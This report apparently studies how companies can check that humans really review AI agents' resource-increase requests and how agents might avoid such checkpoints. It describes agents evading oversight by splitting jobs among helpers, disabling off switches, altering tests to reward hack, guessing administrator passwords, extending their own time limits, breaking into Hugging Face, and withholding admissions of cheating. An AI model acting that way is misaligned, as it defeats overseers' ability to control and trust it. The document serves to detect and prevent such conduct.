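The temporary increase makes more sense when the job can't run at all under the old limit. If a single version needed a machine with 96 processors, an agent with a cap of 64 would finish nothing overnight. The company could let software raise that agent's cap to 128 until morning, but only once per request and only if the task record already names the larger machine. The shared allowance of 640 extra processors would cover ten such increases, and an eleventh agent would have to wait.

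Requests that stay open still need a final deadline. After 24 hours the software could refresh the usage figures and ask the owner whether the job still matters, then close the request if the owner doesn't reply. By then the agent in the example would have finished 48 of its 96 versions and would need 512 processors for only three more hours.

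## Testing whether approvers read what they approve

A reviewer with a complete request page and five minutes to read it can still press "Approve" without reading, and the log records that approval the same way as a careful one. To tell the two apart, the company has to give reviewers some requests they ought to refuse and count how many they refuse. Anthropic did this with permission prompts, the messages a coding agent displays to request approval to run a command, and published the results in August 2026.

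### Anthropic's experiment

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

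The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
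| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it. Among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, about 5% did, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

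Fatigue may explain the whole decline, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. A company that gives its reviewers fewer requests may avoid the drop from 17% to 5% and still have reviewers who miss most of the bad ones. The earlier comparison of a broad and a narrow rule assumed that a fresh reviewer stops 80% of bad requests and an overloaded one 30%. With 17% and 5% instead, the narrow rule would still stop more bad events than the broad one (0.12 a day against 0.05), but only about one in eight of the total.

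Quota reviewers may do better, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were in the middle of another task when the prompt appeared, whereas a quota reviewer has sat down to review. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so it is hard to say whether those who caught the command were reading closely or were just more inclined to refuse.

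Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he accepts the finding about people but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

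Anthropic also compared sessions from real work that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### How people treat prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

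Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions people did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although the people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

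An experienced user can supervise an agent this way only while watching it. Nobody watches most of the company's 500 agents, so the company can't count on someone interrupting an agent after a careless approval.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. These are self-reports, and people may well understate how often they approve actions without reading them. Still, the results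 suggest that a company shouldn't choose its quota reviewers by their reputation for thorough code review.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting how far an agent can be trusted, cites research on it going back to 1983. People who supervise a competent system become slower, less engaged and more prone to approve by reflex. After an agent has made fifty sound requests in a row, an approver can easily approve the next one without reading it.

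### Whether an increase request is more like a prompt or a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Rubber-stamping would be less of a worry if reviewers treated increase requests as they treat plans. None of these studies measured approvals of quota or budget requests, so any claim about how reviewers treat them is an inference.

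An increase request resembles a prompt because it arrives when the agent can't continue as intended, and the reviewer can settle it with one click. It also resembles a plan because it is fairly rare and covers a whole job, with a purpose, an amount and a duration that the reviewer can change. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing a single action and refusing an entire approach. With a request for 512 processors, a reviewer may need to refuse either the number or the idea of running 100 versions.

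The company can influence which of the two it gets. Reviewers are likely to approve a message that contains only "64 → 512" and a button without much thought, as they do other prompts. A page showing the task, the cost and the results so far gives them information they can use to question the request. Some people may also care more about resources than about commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or budget wanted it to check in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the other developers.

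But the 39% is a poor guide to how many bad requests a reviewer would catch. Users can reject a safe plan and have the agent revise it because they prefer another design, so the figure includes rejections based on taste as well as caution. An approver who reads plans closely can also miss a detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, such as 5,120 processors where the plan needs 512.

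Small purchases are probably the closest case that has been measured. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action separately, 12 approved $12 travel insurance and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass, though neither was part of the task. Overall, this group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions.

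That is far better than 13.6%, and several differences could explain it. The actions came with plain-language descriptions, the session was short, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had reason to stay alert. They were much less strict when an unrequested action looked helpful: 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Approvers would probably see a request for more processors to finish an assigned job as more like the phone call than the lounge pass.

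### Why the approval rate proves little

If 98% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. The table assumes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Misses 6 of the 20 bad requests | 14 | 0 | 98.6% |
| Refuses one request in 50 at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98.0% |
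| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A reviewer who rejects only the bad requests has the same approval rate as one who rejects the same number at random. A rate of exactly 100% over many requests is suspicious if the company knows that some were bad, but almost any reviewer, careful or not, could have a rate of 97 or 98%. Anthropic says that most of the prompts its users approve are probably for safe, routine commands, and its case that people aren't reading them rests on the seeded command.

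Hospitals have studied this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns a doctor when a drug may be harmful, for example because of an allergy, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2% of such warnings. Pharmacists and physicians then checked the records and judged between 29.4 and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

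One of the 23 studies illustrates why the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well doctors handle alerts. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidneys, but the raters judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

Many alerts deserve to be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study at another hospital, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. These alerts are only loosely comparable to agents' requests, because an alert warns against a doctor's decision, while an increase request is the agent's own proposal. But in both cases, somebody has to judge a sample of the decisions against the records.

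### Testing the company's own reviewers

A seeded request is a harmless test request, placed among the real ones, that the reviewer should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes the same method under the name "habituation testing", in which someone occasionally injects a materially wrong action and software intercepts it if the reviewer approves. Interception is simple for quota requests because the company's own software raises the cap, so it can recognise a test request and leave the cap unchanged.

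A good seeded request contains a fault that a careful reviewer could find in five minutes. The examples from the model comparison would work:

- The agent asks for 512 processors while 52 of its 64 are idle.
- The task record specifies 20 versions, and the request is for 100.
- The agent has used 768 processor-hours on work that should have taken 128.
- The request asks for 5,120 processors, although the stated job needs 512.

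Two people should agree in advance that each test request deserves a refusal and write down why. The software should submit these requests at random times and under the names of ordinary agents, since a reviewer who notices that every test comes from "agent-499" will pass without reading anything else. It seems fairer to tell reviewers that tests exist, but not when they will happen. Tests should also be rare, because reviewers might be more suspicious than usual if a third of the queue were bad, as in Yan's experiment.

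Suppose the company's two reviewers receive one seeded request each working day for four weeks and refuse 14 of the 20. Their measured catch rate is 70%, but 20 is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n trials (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.7 and n = 20, it runs from about 48 to 85%. If the narrow rule flags 0.7 bad events a day, the reviewers might therefore be stopping anything from 0.34 to 0.60 of them.

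A fall to 10 of 20 the next month could easily be due to chance, and so could a difference between two reviewers with ten tests each. The company would need about 80 seeded requests, or 16 weeks at this pace, to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way. With so few tests, the company is better off judging the checkpoint as a whole than ranking individual reviewers.

The company also needs to measure how often reviewers refuse sound requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would have a catch rate of 100%. It can do this by having someone else check a sample of real refusals, or by adding test requests that are plainly sound.

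Reviewers' reasons for refusing help to interpret the score. If a reviewer refuses the agent with 52 idle processors because "512 is a lot", the decision is right, but the reviewer probably hasn't looked at the usage records. If only 11 of the 14 refusals name the actual fault, a stricter catch rate that counts only those 11 is 55%, with an interval of about 34 to 74%.

Decision time is useful mainly when it is very short. Yan's participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, which may be enough for a lounge pass. But a reviewer who approves 512 processors in eight seconds can't have compared the usage records with the result files. A long review proves less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their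 confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A quota reviewer could likewise spend five minutes looking at a graph of 64 busy processors without checking what they had produced.

The company can also send the same requests to both reviewers, hiding each one's decision from the other. Simple agreement is misleading here. Suppose each reviewer refuses 20 of 1,000 requests and they have only ten refusals in common. They agree on 980 requests, or 98%, but on only half of the refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

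κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two people who each refuse 2% of requests at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so an observed agreement of 98% gives a κ of (0.98 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.49. In the review by Poly and colleagues, raters of drug alerts reached 0.79 to 0.97 with written criteria, so a low figure may mean that the company's rules for granting requests are too vague. High agreement doesn't prove that anyone is reading, because two reviewers who approve everything agree every time, so the shared sample has to include seeded requests.

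Under *Agent Reliability Profiles*, a deployment counts as having human approval only if the logs show reviewers taking time over requests, sometimes changing them and sometimes refusing them. If the logs show reviewers accepting requests reflexively, the institution has to classify the agent as one that acts on its own and asks for help when it is unsure, whatever the settings require. The company could adopt the same rule and stop describing an increase as "human-approved" when its reviewers fail the test.

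### What might make reviewers catch more

**Sending fewer requests** is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The decline in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this remedy. Turan's simulated reviewer also does better with a lighter load, but only because he assumed it would. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes one medical centre's redesign of a system that had produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The new version produced 75% fewer alerts and staff accepted it more readily, but their acceptance doesn't show that they caught more errors.

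Yan's experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for participants who decided on everything, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. The sessions were too short to show much about fatigue, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

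A checkpoint is an "ask" rule, which defers each decision to a reviewer. If the company already knows it would refuse a request, software should refuse it automatically. For example, if agents in a test project never need GPUs, software should block their GPU requests, since a busy reviewer might approve one.

None of these studies tested rotating reviewers. If fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5% and a break restores attention, handing over to someone else after an hour should help, but only by restoring performance to the level of a fresh reviewer. A reviewer who has just taken over may also miss a slow series of small requests.

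A written reason may not show that an approver read the request. Doctors commonly give a reason when they override an alert, but it is often a stock phrase. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%). The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%. Quota reviewers who had to write a reason would probably soon settle on a phrase like "needed for task".

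It may work better to ask the reviewer for a fact found only in the records, such as the number of versions the agent has finished. Software can then check the answer. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. Developers who inspect line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, though the survey can't establish that inspecting changes made them more careful.

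The request page described in the last section puts measured facts before the agent's claims, but this layout may improve accuracy less than one would hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The company should therefore run its seeded requests on both the old page and the new one before concluding that the new page improves decisions.

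**Warning people about automation bias.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that rents machines to compare statistical models probably isn't high-risk, so the company most likely has no such duty towards its reviewers.

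Awareness may not help much. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and approve more actions. However, knowing about incidents is not quite the same as knowing about one's own bias.

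**The company could require a second reviewer for requests above 256 processors.** At two such requests a day, this would add ten minutes of work. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of bad requests would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent, but mistakes rarely are. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so people did worst where they were most needed. Two people who read the same misleading justification may fail together even more often. The second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's answer.

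Adding an automated reviewer is the remedy with the strongest quantitative evidence, though that evidence concerns commands, not quotas. In the experiment, adding human review after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Running the classifier after human review would have stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved. This suggests running an automated check on quota increases after a person approves them and before the cap goes up, so that the software can send back doubtful approvals.

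Anthropic's earlier tests give a better idea of the errors to expect. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. An automated quota reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "compare the models" as consent to use 512 processors.

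The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on those cases. An automated quota reviewer should likewise get the task record and usage figures without the agent's justification. It also shouldn't learn what to approve from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

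Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. An engineer at Gusto still checks every action by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure. These are customer stories on a vendor's site, and they don't include catch rates. Before relying on its own automated reviewer, the company should test it on the 20 seeded requests, and on a few hundred sound ones to see how many it wrongly blocks.

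## Testing whether agents avoid the checkpoint

Even a careful reviewer can refuse only the requests that agents send. So the company also has to find out what its agents do when they need more than 64 virtual processors but don't request a quota increase.

### Thrift, poor judgement and avoidance

Suppose three research agents each have to compare 100 versions of a statistical model, and none of them asks for a higher cap.

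- Agent A needs six processor-hours for each version. It keeps its 64 processors busy and finishes in a little over nine hours. This is thrift.
- Agent B needs 32 processor-hours for each version and takes 50 hours. Its owner needed the results the next morning, and a reviewer would have granted the extra processors. This is poor judgement.
- Agent C also needs 32 processor-hours for each version. It starts seven helper agents, each with its own cap of 64, and finishes in just over six hours on 512 processors that no reviewer approved. This is avoidance.

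Avoidance is behaviour that keeps an agent from triggering a checkpoint that its resource use should trigger. It need not be intentional, since agent C may split all its work among helpers regardless of the limit. The reviewer sees no request in any of the three cases, so the company needs other records to tell them apart. Tests for avoidance won't detect an agent misusing capacity it already has, as ROME did, because that agent has no checkpoint to avoid.

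Agents often judge resources poorly even when there is no checkpoint to avoid. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for model use. It could check its spending at any time, and the researchers encouraged it to use what remained. One agent spent just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%. The researchers who had written the two papers rejected both results, so the agents had not simply completed the work for less. They were not avoiding review either, because they already had the credit and needed nobody's approval to spend it.

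A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had the opposite problem. Software restarted this agent whenever it stopped early, so it was bound to run out of either time or money. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

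Other experiments found similar rigidity. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its budget was 30 or 100. *AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but not when they had to decide which software tools were worth building. Training on the abstract exercise did not always help with the practical one. So when an agent doesn't request processors it needs, poor judgement is a better first guess than an attempt to avoid review.

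### When staying silent is the better choice

An agent can also judge its needs correctly and still have good reason not to ask. A simple model illustrates this; its numbers are invented. The agent asks if

qV − d − (1 − q)c > U.

Here q is the chance of approval, V is the value of the result with more resources, d is the loss from waiting for a decision, c is the loss from a refusal, and U is the value of the best result within the existing cap.

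With q = 0.8, V = 10, c = 2 and U = 5, a request is worth 6.6 to the agent if the delay reduces its value by 1, so the agent asks. If the delay reduces the value by 3, the request is worth 4.6, and the agent takes the 5 it can get without asking. It has hidden nothing, and the company's only mistake was to answer slowly. The agent would stop asking once the delay reduced the value by more than 2.6.

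Refusals also discourage agents from asking. With a delay penalty of 1, the agent asks only if it expects approval more than two-thirds of the time. If reviewers refuse half of all requests, including many sound ones, agents that track the results may stop sending sound requests too.

The formula assumes that an agent whose request fails ends up with nothing, as it might if the company suspends it or closes the job. If it can instead go back to working under the old cap, a refusal leaves it with U − c, and the condition becomes

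qV + (1 − q)(U − c) − d > U.

At a delay penalty of 3, the request is now worth 5.6 instead of 4.6, so the agent asks. Keeping the old limit while a request is open was already the best default for the owner's work, and it also makes agents more likely to ask.

Real agents don't necessarily calculate anything like this. But training can produce the same pattern if it rewards the choices that come out ahead.

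### How training could teach an agent not to ask

Before language-model agents existed, researchers studied whether a learning agent will come to avoid people who interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If each trip brings in one box, going outside earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot has reason to stay inside and sort even though its owner wants the boxes carried in. If refusals stop half of an agent's large jobs, the agent can learn to prefer small ones in the same way.

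Whether an agent learns to avoid the checkpoint depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate the reward that each action leads to. After each step, they update the estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted value for what comes next. Q-learning takes that value from the best next action available, even if a person forced a different one, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, forced or not.

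In an example from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, an agent chooses between two tasks, and the reward at each step counts half as much as the reward at the step before. The safe task gives a reward of 0.9 per step, so it is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. The better task gives 1 per step and is worth 2, but a person can interrupt it and cut the reward to zero. If that happens half the time, the better task is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to choose the safe task, while Q-learning keeps choosing the better one as if nobody would ever interrupt again. Orseau and Armstrong call Q-learning safely interruptible, and they show how to repair Sarsa by updating it with the action it would have chosen itself.

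Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to other cases where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. They tested four algorithms in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

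| Learning rule | Takes the intervention into account? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa, which updates with the action the agent would have chosen | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa, which updates with the action that happened | Yes, for later steps | Yes | No |
| An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn most | Yes | Yes | No |

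The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored every change to their actions, including the harmful one the whisky caused.

A third world had a supervised task and an unsupervised one. Empirical Sarsa moved to the unsupervised task and got a reward of 1, although honest work on the supervised task would have given it 2. The evolution strategy learned to satisfy the supervisor and still collect the reward that the supervision was meant to block. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept misbehaving openly and getting caught. They got less reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are preferable because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

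Developers train most language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. It attributes safe interruptibility to whether an algorithm can learn from someone else's behaviour (off-policy) or learns only from its own (on-policy). Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation fails, since Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores interventions. They argue that an algorithm's response to interventions depends on its objective, and that methods that maximise total reward adapt to them. None of the four algorithms they studied is a policy-gradient method, so applying the result to today's agents is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

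The problem is also harder with refused quota requests than with interruptions. Interrupting a robot overrides its action, but a refusal comes after the agent has acted by sending the request, so the agent receives it as an ordinary result of that action. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning takes account of an intervention if the designer treats it as part of the environment. So choosing a different learning rule probably won't keep an agent from learning that requests get refused.

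The reward can discourage an agent from asking. *PACT* (2026), a design for robots that assist people, scores each decision about whether to ask a question. Correctly staying silent scores 1, a needed question scores 1 minus a penalty k, an unneeded question scores −k, and wrongly staying silent scores −1. If the chance that the question is needed is p, asking scores p − k on average and silence scores 1 − 2p, so asking is better only if p exceeds (1 + k) / 3. With no penalty the threshold is 33%, and with a penalty of 0.5 it is 50%. A penalty is reasonable because needless questions waste people's time, but for quota requests a high one would teach agents to stay silent in the doubtful cases that a reviewer might want to see.

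Many agents learn from a simpler reward that depends only on whether the task succeeded. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), such training can't strengthen an action the agent never tries. When models rarely switched away from a familiar action at the start, training made them switch even less. The experiments did not involve asking for help, but requests could plausibly become rarer in the same way. If an agent asks in one run out of 1,000, about 61% of training batches of 500 runs contain no requests, and the agent can't learn from those batches that asking helps.

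### What agents do when something blocks them

Developers have reported agents working around limits for some time. In 2024, Sakana AI said that its AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to edit its own code to extend a time limit. In a much more serious case in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

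*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that some tasks in that evaluation were impossible as configured, and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of what the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI's own review named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

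Gomez tested whether agents behave better if they have such an exit. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with defective tests, which rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong answers. An agent could pass by reward hacking, which here meant writing expected answers into the program or altering the tests. Some agents got a tool for reporting the defect to an independent authority, some got a written policy against reward hacking, some got both and some got neither. In each condition, every model attempted each problem five times, for a total of 360 runs.

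| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy seem to work independently. The tool alone cut the odds of reward hacking by a factor of 2.1, and the policy alone by a factor of 4.1. Together they cut the odds by a factor of 9.2, close to the product of their separate effects (8.8). Adding a single sentence to the prompt reduced reward hacking less than the policy did, leaving the rate at 16.9%. Agents with both measures solved about as many problems as agents with neither, which suggests that the measures didn't make agents give up.

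Results varied widely between models. Six of the eight stopped reward hacking entirely when they had both measures, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with either measure alone than with neither. Gomez left out models that hacked in fewer than 8% of baseline runs, so the 23.6% is higher than a typical model's rate. The sample was also small, with only nine problems.

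Another experiment, in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), came closer to resource limits. It added obstacles, such as a read-only folder or a full disk, to repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When only outside help could clear the obstacle, agents had enough evidence of this after 7.5 steps on average, but made about 39 more tool calls. Of these runs, 34.0% used up all 80 permitted steps when agents had no tool for calling a person, compared with 6.7% when they had one.

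Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled tests. These attempts appeared in 3.89% of runs without the tool and 0.68% with it. All of them came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. The steps just after a refusal or a limit hit are therefore a good place for the company to look for workarounds.

The agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so having a way to stop doesn't fully explain the tool's effect. The tool also came with instructions to hand over problems that the agent couldn't fix. It helped some models far more than others. Qwen3-Coder 30B called for help in only 19.7% of the blocked runs. The tool also led to ten calls for help in cases where trying again would have worked.

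An older experiment suggests the same. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so agents could pass only by cheating. When the agents could flag a task for human intervention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

None of these experiments offered agents more resources. Reporting a broken test frees an agent from an impossible task, but an agent that asks for more processors may be refused and still have to do the work, so the effect on workarounds could well be smaller for quota requests. In *Truthgate* (2026), Claude models that had cheated on coding tasks admitted it when asked but almost never volunteered it, and telling them that a channel was unrecorded did not lead them to disclose the remaining cheating. It therefore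 seems worthwhile to ask every agent at the end of a job which machines it used and who approved them, and to compare its answer with the usage records.

### Tests the company can run

The company would have noticed Agent C if it had added up usage by owner. No single agent exceeded 64 processors, but the eight agents working for one owner used 512 together. The company should compute this total hourly, across all projects, and compare it with what the owner's approved tasks need. A large total can be legitimate, because an owner may have eight unrelated jobs. If the eight agents have the same parent, read the same data and write to the same folder, they are probably doing one job that should have gone to a reviewer.

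Usage just below the threshold is a weaker sign. Suppose 95 jobs last month peaked at between 61 and 64 processors, when about 40 would normally do so, judging by records from before the checkpoint. If jobs are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about √40, or 6.3, so 95 is 8.7 standard deviations above the expected count, and the probability of a count at least that high is below one in a trillion.

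Chance can't explain the excess, but several harmless causes can. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, may fill all available capacity, bringing many jobs to exactly 64 processors. A job that would run best on 80 processors also ends up at 64 because of the cap. Jobs also often come in batches. If they arrived in identical groups of ten, the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 6.3, and 95 would be only 2.75 standard deviations above the expected count.

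The company should first separate the jobs whose size the scheduler chose from those whose size an agent chose. If the scheduler accounts for 50 of the extra 55 jobs, the extra jobs are almost no evidence about the agents. For the remaining jobs, the company can test the effect of moving the threshold, for example by lowering it from 64 to 48 processors for a random half of the agents for four weeks. If those agents normally run 200 jobs a month on 49 to 64 processors, each explanation predicts a different result.

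| Explanation | What happens to the 200 jobs | Owner's combined peak use |
|---|---|---|
| Honest need | About 200 requests arrive | Unchanged if reviewers approve them |
| Thrift, or a scheduler that fills capacity | They run on 48 or fewer, somewhat longer | Falls |
| Poor judgement | They hit the limit repeatedly, with few requests | Falls |
| Avoidance | They split into smaller jobs that run at the same time, with few requests | Unchanged |

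Real results will be mixed, and some agents will split jobs because that is a sensible way to do the work. But if only 60 requests arrive and the owners' combined peaks stay the same, someone should read the logs of the other 140 jobs. The test could send reviewers ten extra requests a day for 20 working days. A company whose reviewers can handle only 16 requests a day should run it on a tenth of the agents instead of half.

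Requests per unit of work can reveal a slower change. Suppose the agents complete 10,000 jobs in a month and send 100 requests, and three months later they complete 10,000 but send only 40. The difference of 60 is about five times its standard deviation (√140, or 11.8). Better caps or more efficient code could explain the drop, so the company should count the jobs of the kinds that used to need more than 64 processors. If there are still about 100 a month, it should find out whether the 60 without a request finished late, finished in a reduced form, or used processors elsewhere.

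In a further experiment based on the asking model, reviewers could spend one month answering a random half of the agents within ten minutes and the others at the usual pace. If the agents that get quick answers ask more often for the same kinds of job, delay was discouraging the others from asking. This works only if the agents can learn how long answers take, for example from a notice in their instructions.

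Finally, the company can give agents a test job that cannot run within the cap, such as one that needs a single machine with 96 processors. An agent passes if it asks for the machine or reports that the job can't run, and fails if it quietly substitutes a smaller job or looks for the machine in another project. The test should run in an isolated account, where a workaround can do no harm, and should otherwise look like ordinary work.

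A few clean test runs would be weak evidence that an agent doesn't try to avoid the checkpoint. If an agent attempted a workaround in 3.89% of runs, the rate Chen and colleagues found without the tool, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no attempts in 50 runs. The company would need 76 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.68%, the rate with the tool, the company would need about 440 runs for the same chance.

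### Making avoidance less likely

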